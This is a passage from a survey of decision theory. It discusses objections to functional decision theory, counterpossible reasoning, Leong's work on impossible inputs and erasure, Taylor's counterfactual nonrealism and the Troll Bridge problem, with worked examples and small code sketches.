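3. "If A, then A" is always true.
4. So all of them are true.

The conclusion sounds wrong in particular cases. Squaring the circle is impossible, but the philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought he had done it. It seems obvious that if he had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared. Williamson holds that "they would have cared" and "they would not have cared" are both true, and that we think otherwise because we judge conditionals by a rule of thumb that sometimes misleads us.

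This would make functional decision theory useless. Suppose an agent's function returns "one box". It would then be true that if the function had returned "both boxes", she would have received $1,000, and also that she would have received $1,001,000, $1,000,000 and nothing. If she gave each of these four conditionals probability 1 and calculated expected value in the usual way, she would value two-boxing at $2,002,000, which is more than the two boxes could hold. The agents that searched for proofs had a similar problem with sentences about actions they didn't take.

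Opponents of the orthodox view add impossible worlds to the possible ones so that some counterpossibles can be false. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give an example that supports these opponents. Most computer scientists believe that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check, and internet encryption relies on this. If this belief were false, the encryption would fail. That conditional seems correct now and would still seem correct after somebody proved its "if" clause impossible.

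Schwarz doesn't think it is enough that some counterpossibles seem better than others. Mathematicians prove that there is no largest prime by supposing that there is one and deriving a contradiction. They accept whatever follows, however absurd. If the agent reasons the same way about her function, she can derive that the second box is empty, that it holds a million dollars, and that it contains a round square.

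Schwarz also doubts that the agent's probabilities would stay coherent when she imagines her function having a different output. She presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, which imply that the function does *not* have that output. She would then be certain of the axioms and certain that something they imply is false, which the rules of probability forbid. Yudkowsky and Soares claim the support of a theorem of James Joyce's, which shows that agents whose preferences meet certain conditions maximise expected utility, but Schwarz points out that the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

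Schwarz's third worry is about how much else should change if we suppose that a function had returned something different for one problem, including whether its output for a similar problem would also differ. A commenter under his post gave the example of an aircraft with three identical autopilots, whose controls follow the majority in case a cosmic ray corrupts one of them. An autopilot that considers only the effects of its own command reasons that the command matters only if one of the others has malfunctioned, since otherwise they would outvote it. In that case, the safest choice might be to divert to the nearest airport. Schwarz changed the autopilots to three human pilots who vote using the same data. He admitted that causal decision theory seems to tell them to divert when they should carry on, which he called perplexing.

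The commenter thought that functional autopilots would do even worse. If an autopilot supposed that it had sent a different command on every similar occasion, the aircraft wouldn't be where its instruments show it to be, and the autopilot would crash it. Schwarz disagreed, since we can often assess a supposition we know is false. On Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, the earlier commands were outputs for different instrument readings, so they belong to different nodes. Whether supposing a different present command also changes the earlier ones depends on whether the graph connects those nodes to the present one, and the definition doesn't specify when it should.

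Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory is its lack of a good account of counterpossibles. They reply that the difficulty is technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what follows if the twin prime conjecture is false, although that supposition may well be contradictory. And the agent needs to consider impossible suppositions only in questions such as "How would this predictor's prediction change if my function had a different output?", which people seem to handle fairly well.

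The example of the mathematicians helps only up to a point, because they don't know yet whether the supposition is impossible. An agent who is still deliberating doesn't know either, but one who has worked out her own output does. Restricting the questions helps more. If a predictor runs the agent's function and copies the answer, we can easily say what it would have predicted without saying what would have happened to the rest of arithmetic. But this works because we already know how the predictor operates. Pearl has a method for working out causal graphs from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares have no such method for graphs of subjunctive dependence. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, and they aren't sure that Pearl's kind of graph can represent such dependence satisfactorily.

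In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that the theory is a "promissory note" without an account of these suppositions. When he tries to imagine the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336, he imagines laws of nature so different from ours that there are no atoms. If a different output from the agent's function changed the world that much, every option except the one she takes would lead to a world with nothing of value in it.

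### Bombs and blackmail

In his best-known objection, MacAskill accepts functional decision theory's graph. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, long dead, ran a simulation of her and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. It left a note saying that it predicted she would take the right box, so there is a bomb in the left one. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

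An agent who follows functional decision theory takes the left box. If her function returns "left", the simulation almost certainly returned "left" too, in which case there is no bomb and she pays nothing. She would take the right box only if burning to death were worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

MacAskill says this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who is certain of her situation and of what each option would give her should take the option that gives her the most. The agent can see the bomb and can avoid it for only $100.

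Defenders of the theory deny that they break the principle. They say their opponents have listed an impossible outcome as an option. With a perfect predictor, nobody ever sees the bomb and takes the left box anyway, just as nobody defects while an exact twin cooperates. The story specifies what the agent will do before she is asked to choose. If she does something else, the story was false, and under the predictor's rule there is no bomb.

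Real predictors are imperfect, so defenders consider two cases. If the predictor reasoned correctly about the agent, she cannot take the left box and find the bomb in it. If it blundered, she should take the right box. She should weigh the two cases by their probabilities, and the predictor is vastly more likely to have reasoned correctly.

An opponent can answer that an agent who sees a bomb and takes the left box knows for certain which case she is in. Defenders reply that her choice can't make the predictor less accurate than it was. But they are holding the predictor's reliability fixed and letting the bomb vary, although she can see the bomb in front of her. Horgan likewise held reliability fixed and let the box's contents vary in 1981, but he was discussing the ordinary Newcomb problem, in which the agent can't see inside the box. Defenders can fairly say that they don't knowingly choose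 the smaller payoff. Their opponents can then object to the claim that there would have been no bomb, which seems to be a factual mistake and not merely odd advice.

In Schwarz's example, an agent has done something that would ruin her if it became public, and a blackmailer who is very good at predicting people demands $1, once only. An agent following functional decision theory refuses, because people who refuse rarely receive such demands. Schwarz thinks that of course she should pay, since not being blackmailed is no longer one of her options.

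A commenter objected in 2022 that the functional agent might well pay, depending on how often the blackmailer makes mistakes. A similar example from Yudkowsky and Soares shows how this works. Let e be the probability that someone who would refuse gets blackmailed anyway, and assume that someone who would pay always gets blackmailed. If ruin costs $1,000,000, refusing costs e × $1,000,000 on average, and paying costs the amount demanded. The functional agent therefore refuses a demand for $1,000 if e is below 0.1%, but she refuses a demand for $1 only if e is below one in a million. Schwarz replied that his objection needs only one sufficiently reliable blackmailer. He is right, but his example is more extreme than it first appears.

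Another defender had argued that an agent facing blackmail may be a hypothetical agent in the blackmailer's reasoning, and very likely is one if she refuses. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

Schwarz also describes a case in which functional agents seem to do worse even though nobody set out to punish them. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. So he has children, whereas a causal agent would stay childless and happy. Commenters replied that the father can't have faced quite the same choice, or that every ancestor must have faced it too, back to one who had no such reason. Schwarz answered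 that the man needs only some evidence that his father's choice was the same, and said he would like to see the theory properly applied to the case.

Both sides say that their agents do better. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that theirs do at least as well as any others in every *fair* problem, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog imagines a government that tortures anyone who believes the theory. A commenter replied that one could invent such a government for any theory, which seems right but doesn't settle what fairness is. Causal decision theorists say that even Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff depends on what is already in the box. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that their own claim faces a difficulty, because a game could punish everyone who acts like a particular functional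 agent. The outcome would depend only on behaviour, but that agent couldn't win and others could.

Schwarz grants that an engineer might build functional agents so that they are blackmailed less often. He would prefer to build causal agents with enough pride to also refuse to pay, or enough concern for others to cooperate with a twin. He accepts that neither side can prove its case about blackmail from neutral premises. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* also calls the debate an impasse, and suggests treating the theory as an account of commitment.

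### Which processes run the function

The remaining objections are about which arrows belong in the causal graph. MacAskill points out that a predictor can do well without running anything like the agent's function. For example, Scots might tend to take one box and the English both, and the predictor might know only where the agent comes from. On the most natural reading, the output of the agent's function has no connection with that prediction, so an agent that follows functional decision theory takes both boxes. MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting people are like this, and that the case for one-boxing never depended on how the predictor worked.

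Abram Demski, one of the writers of *Embedded Agency*, suggested to MacAskill that defenders could accept two-boxing in these cases. This reply is sensible and matches the advice for the Omega that reads a coloured dot. But defenders who accept it can no longer argue for one-boxing simply on the grounds that one-boxers end up rich, because one-boxers end up rich in these cases too.

MacAskill's next objection concerns borderline cases. Suppose some physical condition makes people take one box and also mechanically causes money to appear in it. A functional agent with this condition treats the connection as a mere correlation and takes both boxes. Now suppose a person instead checks for the condition and puts the money in the box when she finds it. If she counts as a predictor, the agent should take one box. But we could replace her with someone who barely understands what she is doing, or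 make the mechanism gradually more like a mind. At some point a tiny physical change would reverse what the agent should do.

This is a serious problem if a process either runs the agent's function or doesn't. If dependence comes in degrees, the expected payoffs can change smoothly along the series. The advice still switches at some point, but only where the two options are almost equally good, as in any theory that compares expected payoffs.

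The most fundamental objection is that no physical fact settles which function a process computes. MacAskill compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, so the two compute different functions. If the foreigners use the sign to mark positive numbers, the two compute the same function and write the answer differently. The physical facts about the machines are the same either way. So whether Omega ran the agent's function, and therefore what functional decision theory advises, also depends on how we interpret Omega's symbols.

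As it stands, the example is a bigger problem for the definition of subjunctive dependence than for the graph. Both displays would have been different if the correct sum had been different, however we read the minus sign, so we can draw arrows from the sum to both displays and reverse the sign on one of them. The definition fails because it requires two systems to compute the *same* function, which is also why it fails for the opponent who copies an agent 80% of the time.

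MacAskill expects the difficulty to return for any replacement. Most accounts of physical computation match the states of a physical system to the steps of a calculation. If any matching is allowed, a complicated system performs many calculations at once. Part of the American economy might happen to match the agent's decision function, and she would then have to suppose that the economy would have been different if she had decided differently. Changing the notation doesn't answer this version, because the question is now whether there is an arrow at all. An answer would have to rule out artificial matchings, and formal work on which computation a system carries out has investigated whether that is possible.

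### Inexact copies

Few agents will ever meet an exact copy of themselves, even if we could always recognise one. Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless apply their theory to people who are only similar. In one example, each of ten agents can pay $1,000 to vote, and each receives $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. Causal agents stay at home if they expect the others to, whereas functional agents vote because each expects the others to reason as she does. In another example, someone who hates exercise goes to the gym today because next week's decision will be so similar that she can expect to make the same choice then.

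*Embedded Agency* raises the general question of how an agent's control over a model of itself should weaken as the model becomes less exact. Yudkowsky and Soares say only that the dependence gets weaker when the predictor's model is imperfect. Soares and Fallenstein describe an artificial agent in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. The payoffs are again 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and, if only one defects, 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator.

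Let c be the probability that the programmers cooperate if the agent's function returns "cooperate", and let d be the probability that they cooperate if it returns "defect". Then cooperating is worth 2c, and defecting is worth 3d + (1 − d) = 1 + 2d. The agent should cooperate if

c − d > 1/2

so its output has to change the programmers' chance of cooperating by more than 50 percentage points. If they cooperate exactly when they expect it to, and are equally accurate about both choices, then c is 90% and d is 10%. The difference is 80 points, and the agent should cooperate.

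But we can't work out the difference from the accuracy figure alone. Suppose that 90% of similar agents cooperate and the programmers predict cooperation every time. They are right 90% of the time, but the agent's output has no effect on c or d, so it should defect. The agent's choice should depend on how much the prediction would have changed if its output had been different. In Newcomb's problem this change needs to be only a tenth of a percentage point, because the million is so much larger than the thousand.

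Some defenders reduce the problem by distinguishing a person from her decision procedure, which very different people can share exactly. Two strangers playing a simple game may do the same short calculation and reach the same answer, even though they would draw different pictures if asked. A predictor can reason correctly about that calculation without knowing anything about the rest of an agent's mind.

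This helps with simple games among people who have worked out what to do in them, but less with someone wavering over Newcomb's problem. Her mood, her memories and the last argument she heard may all affect her decision, so it's hard to separate the procedure from the rest of her.

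## Editing what the agent is shown, 2018 to 2020

Functional decision theory gives an agent an output for every observation, including observations she never makes, and the predictors in the standard problems use those outputs. In *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* (2018), Chris Leong asked what such an output means when the predictor is never wrong.

His example is Parfit's hitchhiker with a perfect driver, who takes the hitchhiker to town only if she would pay once she got there. Suppose she never pays. To predict her, the driver has to know what she would do in town, but a perfect driver would never have brought her there. "A non-payer is in town" therefore contradicts the description of the problem. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, including both that she would pay and that she wouldn't.

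The contradiction goes away if the driver makes even rare mistakes. Suppose the driver draws a random number from 1 to 10,000, picks up everybody if it is 1, and otherwise predicts perfectly. If the number is 120, we can still imagine that it had been 1, in which case a non-payer would have reached town and kept her money.

Leong objects to answering questions about a perfect driver by pretending that the driver has a tiny chance of error, because an agent may want to treat the two kinds of driver differently. A hitchhiker might pay a perfect driver but refuse to pay one who errs once in 10,000 cases, and pretending would then lead to the wrong forecast.

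He also considers a driver who asks only whether the hitchhiker could coherently be in town. A perfect driver brings only people who will pay, so if her being there is coherent, she pays. But it's unclear what fact about a hitchhiker would make her being there incoherent. A commitment to refuse in an impossible situation wouldn't, because any situation she is actually in must be possible. And if everything is true in every contradictory situation, nothing distinguishes one from another.

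### Inputs that represent impossible situations

Leong's solution separates the situation from the information that reaches the agent. A driver who predicts perfectly would never take a non-payer to town, but we can still ask what she would decide if she received the observations of someone in town.

He begins with three "world models with holes". Each one lists the facts of a possible stage of the story but leaves out how the hitchhiker makes decisions. He sets the fare at 50 and the loss from being stuck in the desert at 1,000,000.

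| Model | Place | Driver's prediction | Her act in town | Utility | What she observes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (start) | Desert | Depends on her | None | 0 | Desert |
| 2 (end) | Town | She pays | Depends on her | −50 if she pays, otherwise 0 | Desert, then town |
| 3 (end) | Desert | She doesn't pay | None | −1,000,000 | Desert, then still desert |

Each sequence of observations also includes the rules of the problem, as if an oracle had told them to her, so she "observes" that the driver is perfect.

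A *fact-derivation algorithm*, f, then takes a sequence of observations and returns the number of the model that the sequence describes. A *decision algorithm*, d, takes that number and returns an act. Leong passes along a number instead of the model itself because no coherent model of a non-payer in town exists, but d can still take the number 2 as input.

To find out what a non-payer would do in town, we take the observations o that a paying hitchhiker could make there. The fact-derivation algorithm f turns them into the number 2, which we give to the non-payer's decision algorithm d. Leong defines what the non-payer would do as d(f(o)), and a perfect driver is one who always predicts this result correctly.

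| Decision algorithm | Result for input 2 | What the driver does | Her utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always pay | Pay | Takes her to town | −50 |
| Never pay | Don't pay | Leaves her in the desert | −1,000,000 |

The second row is consistent because the non-payer's algorithm receives the number 2 only in the driver's calculation, and the hitchhiker herself never observes the town.

The statement "I won't pay if I find myself in town" now has a definite meaning, even if the driver is perfect and would never take her there. It describes how her algorithm responds to an input. If she did receive that input, she could infer that one of her beliefs was false, such as her belief that the driver is perfect, but she would still have to do something.

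In later comments, another LessWrong user preferred to treat impossible situations as real enough to reason about, by replacing the agent with one of its possible acts. Leong asked what property of an actual hitchhiker "refuses in town" would then describe, since she never gets the chance to refuse. An agent would also need a special logic to reason about contradictory situations without concluding that every statement is true, and only some agents could use one. But every real agent does something with any input, even if it only crashes. The other user thought that inputs were easier to describe but would be harder to reason with in unfamiliar cases. Leong's approach seems better suited to a predictor, who needs a forecast for every agent, including those that can't use the special logic.

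Editing what the agent is shown helps less with suppositions about mathematics. Leong suggests handling "What if the 1000th digit of pi were even?" by presenting the claim to the agent as an observation. This avoids the contradiction, but he admits it gives few hints about how to solve such problems in general. We learn what the agent would do if told the digit was even, but nothing about what else would be different if the digit were even.

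After rereading Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, Leong added a note to his post admitting that the theory already used something very similar. An updateless agent's policy has an entry for every input, whether or not the agent could receive it. Leong thought his main contribution was to examine a part of the theory that people usually overlook. Dai's mathematical intuition takes an input and gives probabilities for whole histories, whereas Leong's fact-derivation algorithm identifies a single model, using only situations that are consistent for some agent.

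Leong named the distinction in *A Short Note on UDT*. A situation is *conditionally consistent* if some agents could be in it and others couldn't. It is *compatible* with the agents who could be in it and *incompatible* with those who couldn't. Being in town is compatible with a hitchhiker who pays and incompatible with one who never pays, but both have a response to the input "town".

### Forgetting that the box is full

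Impossible inputs explain what Omega predicts. Leong turned to what the agent should do in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019).

In the transparent Newcomb problem with a perfect Omega, taking one box is the only choice consistent with the agent seeing the million, so there seems to be nothing to decide. Leong proposed *erasing* part of the problem's description until the rest is consistent with more than one choice.

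Leong wanted every case being compared to be fully consistent, and he called such cases *raw counterfactuals*. A causal decision theorist compares inconsistent cases, in which the agent is the kind of person who defects until the moment of choice and then magically cooperates. Leong thinks this is often a useful shortcut, because altering the whole past to fit a different choice would take a lot of work and usually wouldn't change the answer. The shortcut fails in Newcomb's problem because Omega's prediction is part of the past that it leaves unchanged.

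In the transparent problem, Leong erases what the agent is going to do and, with it, the fact that the box is full. Agents who one-box see the million and take it. Agents who two-box see an empty box and leave with $1,000. One-boxing is clearly better, as long as we count the payoff of each agent at the end of the game, whatever she saw. (We still need an impossible input to say why Omega leaves the box empty for a two-boxer.)

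The method depends on how much of our knowledge about the agent we erase. Suppose that one-boxers then choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and two-boxers between nothing and $10 million. If we erase the fact that the agent wants money, we no longer know which of the later offers she would take, so neither first choice has a definite payoff. To fix this, Leong compares policies that cover all three decisions. The best policy is to take both boxes and then the $10 million, for a total of $10,001,000.

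Erasure also deals with the five-and-ten problem. The agent forgets everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability p and otherwise takes the $10. Its expected payoff is 10 − 5p dollars, so it should set p to zero. It can't be misled by a proof about its own code, since it has forgotten its code. Leong sees the chicken rule as a trick that lets an agent act as though it had forgotten this information without forgetting it.

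A commenter thought that Leong was too quick to call the original problem trivial. In the commenter's example, Omega cooks an agent a dish it predicts she will eat, or serves nothing if there is none. If it serves her a pudding she dislikes, she knows she is going to eat it. She should still refuse, because an agent who would refuse pudding is never served any. The commenter said that her refusal literally makes the situation impossible. Leong preferred to say that nobody can put her in the situation that the input "pudding" represents. The choice of wording makes no difference to Omega, which consults her response to pudding either way.

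The commenter's worry about the word "input" is more serious. An agent can also predict its act through its own reasoning, and that prediction doesn't come from outside. An agent with the chicken rule would defy any proof about what it was going to do, so it never finds one. To ask what it would do after finding such a proof, we would have to edit the agent internally, by changing the result of its search. Leong's method works best when the impossible information is something the agent would see or hear.

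Leong also claimed that a rule for what to forget would solve logical counterfactuals "for free". The commenter doubted that erasure had made the problem smaller, because one can forget many different things, and Leong conceded that he had exaggerated slightly. He had no such rule, and in the example with the two later offers he chose what to erase by checking whether the resulting comparison made sense. That requires someone outside the problem who can already recognise a sensible comparison.

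### Convention and code

By November 2019, Leong had come to doubt that erasing the sight of the full box was the right description of what he was doing. In *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, he pointed out that a two-boxer can't satisfy all of these assumptions:

- She sees the million.
- The million is there only if Omega predicts that she would one-box on seeing it.
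- Omega is perfect.

To compare one-boxing with two-boxing, we have to relax at least one of these conditions. Leong relaxed the first to "she sees a full box *or* Omega simulates her seeing a full box". A two-boxer satisfies the new version because her simulated self sees a full box, even though she finds an empty one.

He thought this was easier to defend as the same problem than deleting what she sees, but he didn't think mathematics required it. In his view, what counts as the same problem is "really just a matter of social convention", and people who discuss transparent Newcomb usually relax this assumption.

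The choice affects the advice. If we keep the million in front of her and let Omega be wrong, two-boxing pays $1,000 more, as causal decision theorists say. So if Leong is right, the two sides may be following different conventions about what is allowed to vary.

Two days later Leong looked at how the wording of a problem suggests a convention. "Omega is a perfect predictor" sounds as if it applies whatever the agent does. "An infallible source tells you that Omega will predict your choice correctly" might apply only to the choice the agent actually makes. "The box contains $1 million" is ambiguous, but "the box contains either nothing or $1 million, and in this case it contains $1 million" presents the first fact as a rule and the second as something that could have been otherwise. Leong saw that this could count against erasure, because a carefully worded problem might already make clear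 which facts can vary, leaving nothing to erase.

A commenter on the November post couldn't see any difficulty. If he is a two-boxer, Omega can simulate him, show the simulation a full box, and see what it does. He wrote a short program in Haskell to show that two-boxing is a consistent outcome. The same idea in Python might look like this:

```
def game(A):
    box = 1000000 if A("full") == "one box" else 0    # Omega's forecast
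    view = "full" if box > 0 else "empty"             # what the agent sees
    return box if A(view) == "one box" else box + 1000
```

For an agent that always takes both boxes, A("full") is "both", so Omega leaves the box empty. The agent then sees "empty", takes both, and gets $1,000. The program runs without contradiction because "full" is only an argument that Omega passes to A.

Leong replied that a valid proof can start from a false premise, so someone still has to show that the program represents the problem. The program replaces the usual phrase "you see a full box" with "you or a simulation of you sees a full box". He agreed with the replacement but wanted a justification for it. The commenter then said they didn't disagree, since Leong was trying to justify what people already did.

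Once written, the program settles what Omega predicts. Convention matters only in choosing a program to represent a story in English. For example, a more literal reader could reject every run in which the agent doesn't see a full box, which would leave only one-boxers. Choosing a program is like deciding which equations describe Ann and her umbrella, though people agree on the program less often.

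### A camera and a spoken report

The program also assumes that the single word "full" covers everything that would reach the agent if the box were full. The following example, which is this report's own, shows what can go wrong when Omega changes only part of an agent's input.

A robot will play the transparent Newcomb problem. It learns about the box from a camera and an attendant. Let S be 1 if the camera shows a full box and 0 otherwise, and let R be 1 if the attendant says the box is full and 0 otherwise. The robot believes that the box is full (F = 1) only if S and R are both 1. An alarm goes off (C = 1) if exactly one of them is 1. The robot then chooses as follows.

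1. If the alarm is on, take one box.
2. If the alarm is off and F = 1, take both boxes.
3. Otherwise, take one box.

Omega examines the robot while the box is still empty, so S and R are both 0. It wants to know what the robot would do if the box were full.

| What Omega edits | S | R | F | C | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The camera signal only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | One box |
| Both signals | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Both boxes |
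| The belief F only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Both boxes |

If Omega edits only the camera signal, it predicts that the robot will one-box and puts the million in the box. The box is then full, so the robot receives both signals, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000. Omega correctly worked out what the robot would do if the camera showed a full box and the attendant didn't report one, but it needed to work out what the robot would do if it received both signals.

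If Omega edits both signals, it correctly forecasts that the robot would take both boxes, so it leaves one box empty. The robot then takes only that box and gets nothing.

Editing the belief also gives the right forecast, but only because the two signals agreed to begin with. Suppose the attendant had already said "full" by mistake. The alarm would be on, setting F to 1 wouldn't turn it off, and Omega would forecast one-boxing. If Omega sets both signals, the forecast is "both boxes" whatever they were before. (Without the alarm, the robot would make the same choice for every pair of signals, and yet this last edit to F would give the opposite forecast, so the result of an internal edit depends on the graph of the robot's workings.)

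An input edit therefore has to include every signal that would be different in the imagined situation and that could affect the choice. To identify those signals, Omega has to know that the camera and the attendant both respond to the box, which it can't learn by studying the robot alone. One way to get a complete input is to set the contents of the box in a model of the whole room and calculate what would reach the robot. The contents in the model then no longer depend on Omega's own forecast, as they normally would, but that does no harm if Omega uses the model only to calculate the signals.

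Leong's method has a similar requirement. He says that if two sequences of observations lead to the same world model, we have to describe the world in more detail, because an agent might respond differently to each sequence. The question may still leave some details open. For example, if the robot's choice depended on the attendant's tone of voice, "What would it do if the box were full?" would have no single answer until Omega chose a tone or gave each possible tone a probability.

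A commenter on a later post about counterfactuals noted that different edits to what we know can give different answers, and was happy to treat the choice as "design freedom" for whoever builds the machine. A predictor has less freedom when the imagined situation can be made to happen. Omega could put money in the robot's box, watch the robot, and see that editing only the camera signal had given the wrong answer.

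### Whether a policy already contains counterfactuals

The later post was *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020), by the researcher Jessica Taylor. One alternative is *counterfactual nonrealism*, which holds that there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. The other is that an agent with a different policy would have had different source code. In the comments, Abram Demski argued that a nonrealist isn't entitled to write an agent as a function of its observations, A(obs). Such a function specifies what the agent would do on every observation, so anyone who uses it already accepts that there are counterfactual facts.

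Demski proposed testing whether a counterfactual is real by asking if it can be true or false whether or not its condition holds. He applied this test to a counterfactual mugging in which the agent has seen the coin land heads and is waiting to find out whether Omega will pay. There are at least three ways to write "she pays on tails".

| Way of writing it | Once we know that the coin fell heads |
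| --- | --- |
| "The coin fell heads, or she pays" | True for every agent |
| The probability that she pays, given that the coin fell tails | Undefined |
| A("tails") = "pay" | True for some agents and false for others |

A nonrealist can accept the first two, because only the third is a substantial claim about the case that didn't happen. Demski said that without the third, there is a fact about how Omega calculates what she would have done, but no *correct* way for Omega to calculate it.

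Taylor replied that the objection makes sense if the observation is itself a logical fact. If it is a sensory input, then "A(obs) = act" is a logical fact about a program, not a logical counterfactual. We can run a fixed program on the word "tails", just as we can multiply two numbers that nobody has multiplied before, without supposing that the program returns something it doesn't. She said she was trying to avoid only logical counterfactuals and did not object to a causal account of the machine that runs the program. Demski agreed that this avoided the problem.

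Taylor's reply works for Omega's question when the agent is a program. For a brain or a robot, we have to say which program the hardware runs and which of its physical states are inputs, and this depends on what the hardware *would* do if other signals arrived. So Demski's point still applies to physical agents, but only as a point about ordinary causal counterfactuals, which Pearl's methods can handle if we have a good causal model. The agent's own question is no easier, because she still has to suppose that A("tails") has a value it doesn't have.

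### Agents that defy a forecast

The robot in the camera example takes both boxes if the box is full and one box if it's empty. If the box revealed a forecast of the robot's actual choice, the robot would do the opposite, like the earlier agent with this policy.

The philosopher Jenann Ismael (2019) examines machines of this kind in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*. Her simplest example is a box with a red light and a green light. When someone feeds it a prediction of which light it will flash, it flashes the other one. Such a machine is easy to build and completely deterministic. The puzzle is that someone who knew the laws of a deterministic universe and its complete earlier state ought to be able to predict the machine, but any prediction they gave it would be false.

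The prediction is one of the causes of the flash, so the predictor has to work out what she herself will predict. Whatever she settles on, the machine will do the opposite, and she has to revise her prediction. More information about the machine or a faster computer wouldn't help. But if she announces "green", a silent observer who hears her can predict red with complete confidence.

Ismael also argues that determinism doesn't guarantee that any predictor inside the universe could know enough to make a perfect forecast. The laws fix the future only if we add that our list of facts is complete. However many facts the predictor collects, something else could be on its way to interfere. Under relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so tomorrow's events depend partly on things too far away to have affected the predictor today.

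This is a reason to treat a perfect Omega as an idealisation, but the machine's policy is still definite. The policy is red if told "green" and green if told "red". Omega can find both responses by editing the input, but it can't find a prediction that will still be true after it is announced to the machine.

Whether Omega runs into this difficulty depends on what it has to predict. In the transparent problem, it has to predict only what the robot would do on seeing a full box. The robot would take both boxes, so Omega leaves the box empty. The robot then takes one box, but this doesn't falsify the prediction, which was about a full box. For the same reason, the hitchhiker can't falsify the prediction of Parfit's driver. If the hitchhiker would refuse to pay in town just to prove the driver wrong, the driver doesn't take them there.

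A predictor that has to forecast the agent's actual choice can still fail if it keeps the forecast secret. Ismael describes an earlier version of the puzzle, from a 1965 paper by Michael Scriven, in which nobody tells the agent the forecast. The agent has the same information as the predictor, simulates the predictor's calculation, and then does the opposite of what it predicts. Philosophers who discussed this version had to ask whether the agent or the predictor could finish calculating first. When the predictor has to reveal its forecast before the agent acts, even unlimited computing speed doesn't help.

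## Attempts to do without logical counterfactuals, 2020 to 2022

A robot learns that its source code is a program called A. It believes it can take either action X or action Y, and it takes X. Later it runs A on everything it had observed before it acted, and A returns X. If the robot was right that it could have taken Y, then it takes Y in some possible world. In that world A returns Y for the same observations, although anyone can check that A returns X.

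Jessica Taylor used this robot in 2020 to argue against logical counterfactuals. Nobody had given a good account of them, and she doubted that anybody could. Someone who supposes that A returns Y can still work out that it returns X, and anything follows from that contradiction. She offered two ways to describe the robot's situation without supposing something impossible.

### No fact about the other action

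Her first answer is counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y, only the actions it takes and the observations it makes. Before it acts, the robot doesn't know which action it will take, so it can consider conditionals such as "if I take Y, Q will follow" and choose the action with the best guaranteed result. The proof-searching agents used the same weak conditionals, which are true whenever the "if" clause is false.

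Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem with an Omega that is never wrong. Before choosing, she can derive that she gets $1,000,000 if she takes one box and $1,000 if she takes both, so she takes one. Afterwards she knows that she didn't take both, so "if I took both boxes, I got a billion dollars" is also true. The conditionals are therefore useful only while she is uncertain about which choice she will make.

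Taylor saw that this makes it hard for one agent to judge another's choice. Omega already knows that the agent will take one box, so every conditional that starts "if she takes both" is true from Omega's point of view. Omega can forecast what she will do by running her program, but it can't use these conditionals to work out whether she chose well.

Taylor thinks nonrealism fits most naturally with timeless decision theory, because the agent adds her observations to her knowledge before considering her options. In the counterfactual mugging, an agent who has heard that the coin fell tails derives that paying would cost her $100 and refusing would cost nothing. She therefore refuses, although before the toss she would have preferred a policy of paying.

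Transparent Newcomb with a perfect Omega causes a different problem. An agent who sees the million can deduce that she won't take the $1,000 as well, so "if I take both boxes, I get X" is vacuously true for every X. If she follows the chicken rule, under which an agent does whatever it can prove it won't do, she takes both boxes, and Omega, foreseeing this, leaves out the million.

Abram Demski, who had himself moved somewhat away from nonrealism, thought that these conditionals were the wrong tool even for a nonrealist. One of his reasons is a puzzle called the happy dance problem. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of receiving some money and thinks there is a 10% chance that she would dance if she got it. She compares two policies by supposing that each of these sentences is true:

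- "If I get the money, I dance." This holds in the 50% of cases with no money and in another 5% with money. Supposing it lowers the chance of money to 5/55, or about 9%.
- "If I get the money, I don't dance." This holds in the 50% of cases with no money and in another 45% with money. The chance of money is then 45/95, or about 47%.

The agent resolves not to dance, as if dancing could stop the money from arriving. Taylor replied that by the time a nonrealist agent considers dancing, she already knows that she has the money. Demski agreed that the problem arises only for updateless agents. The nonrealist avoids it because she doesn't choose policies in advance, but that is also why she does badly in the counterfactual mugging.

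### Troll Bridge

Demski's other objection to the conditionals was a problem he had described in *Troll Bridge*, where he credits all of the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if she crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up −10, and wading through the stream instead 0. The problem adds a story to the logic of the counterexample to Garrabrant's conjecture about short proofs. Here is a simplified version of Demski's agent.

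```
def U():
    if A() == "stay": return 0
    return -10 if arithmetic is inconsistent, and 10 if it is not

def A():
    search for a proof of "A() = cross → U() = 10"
    return "cross" if there is one, and "stay" if there is none
```

Let Q be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10".

1. Suppose that Q is provable and that the agent crosses.
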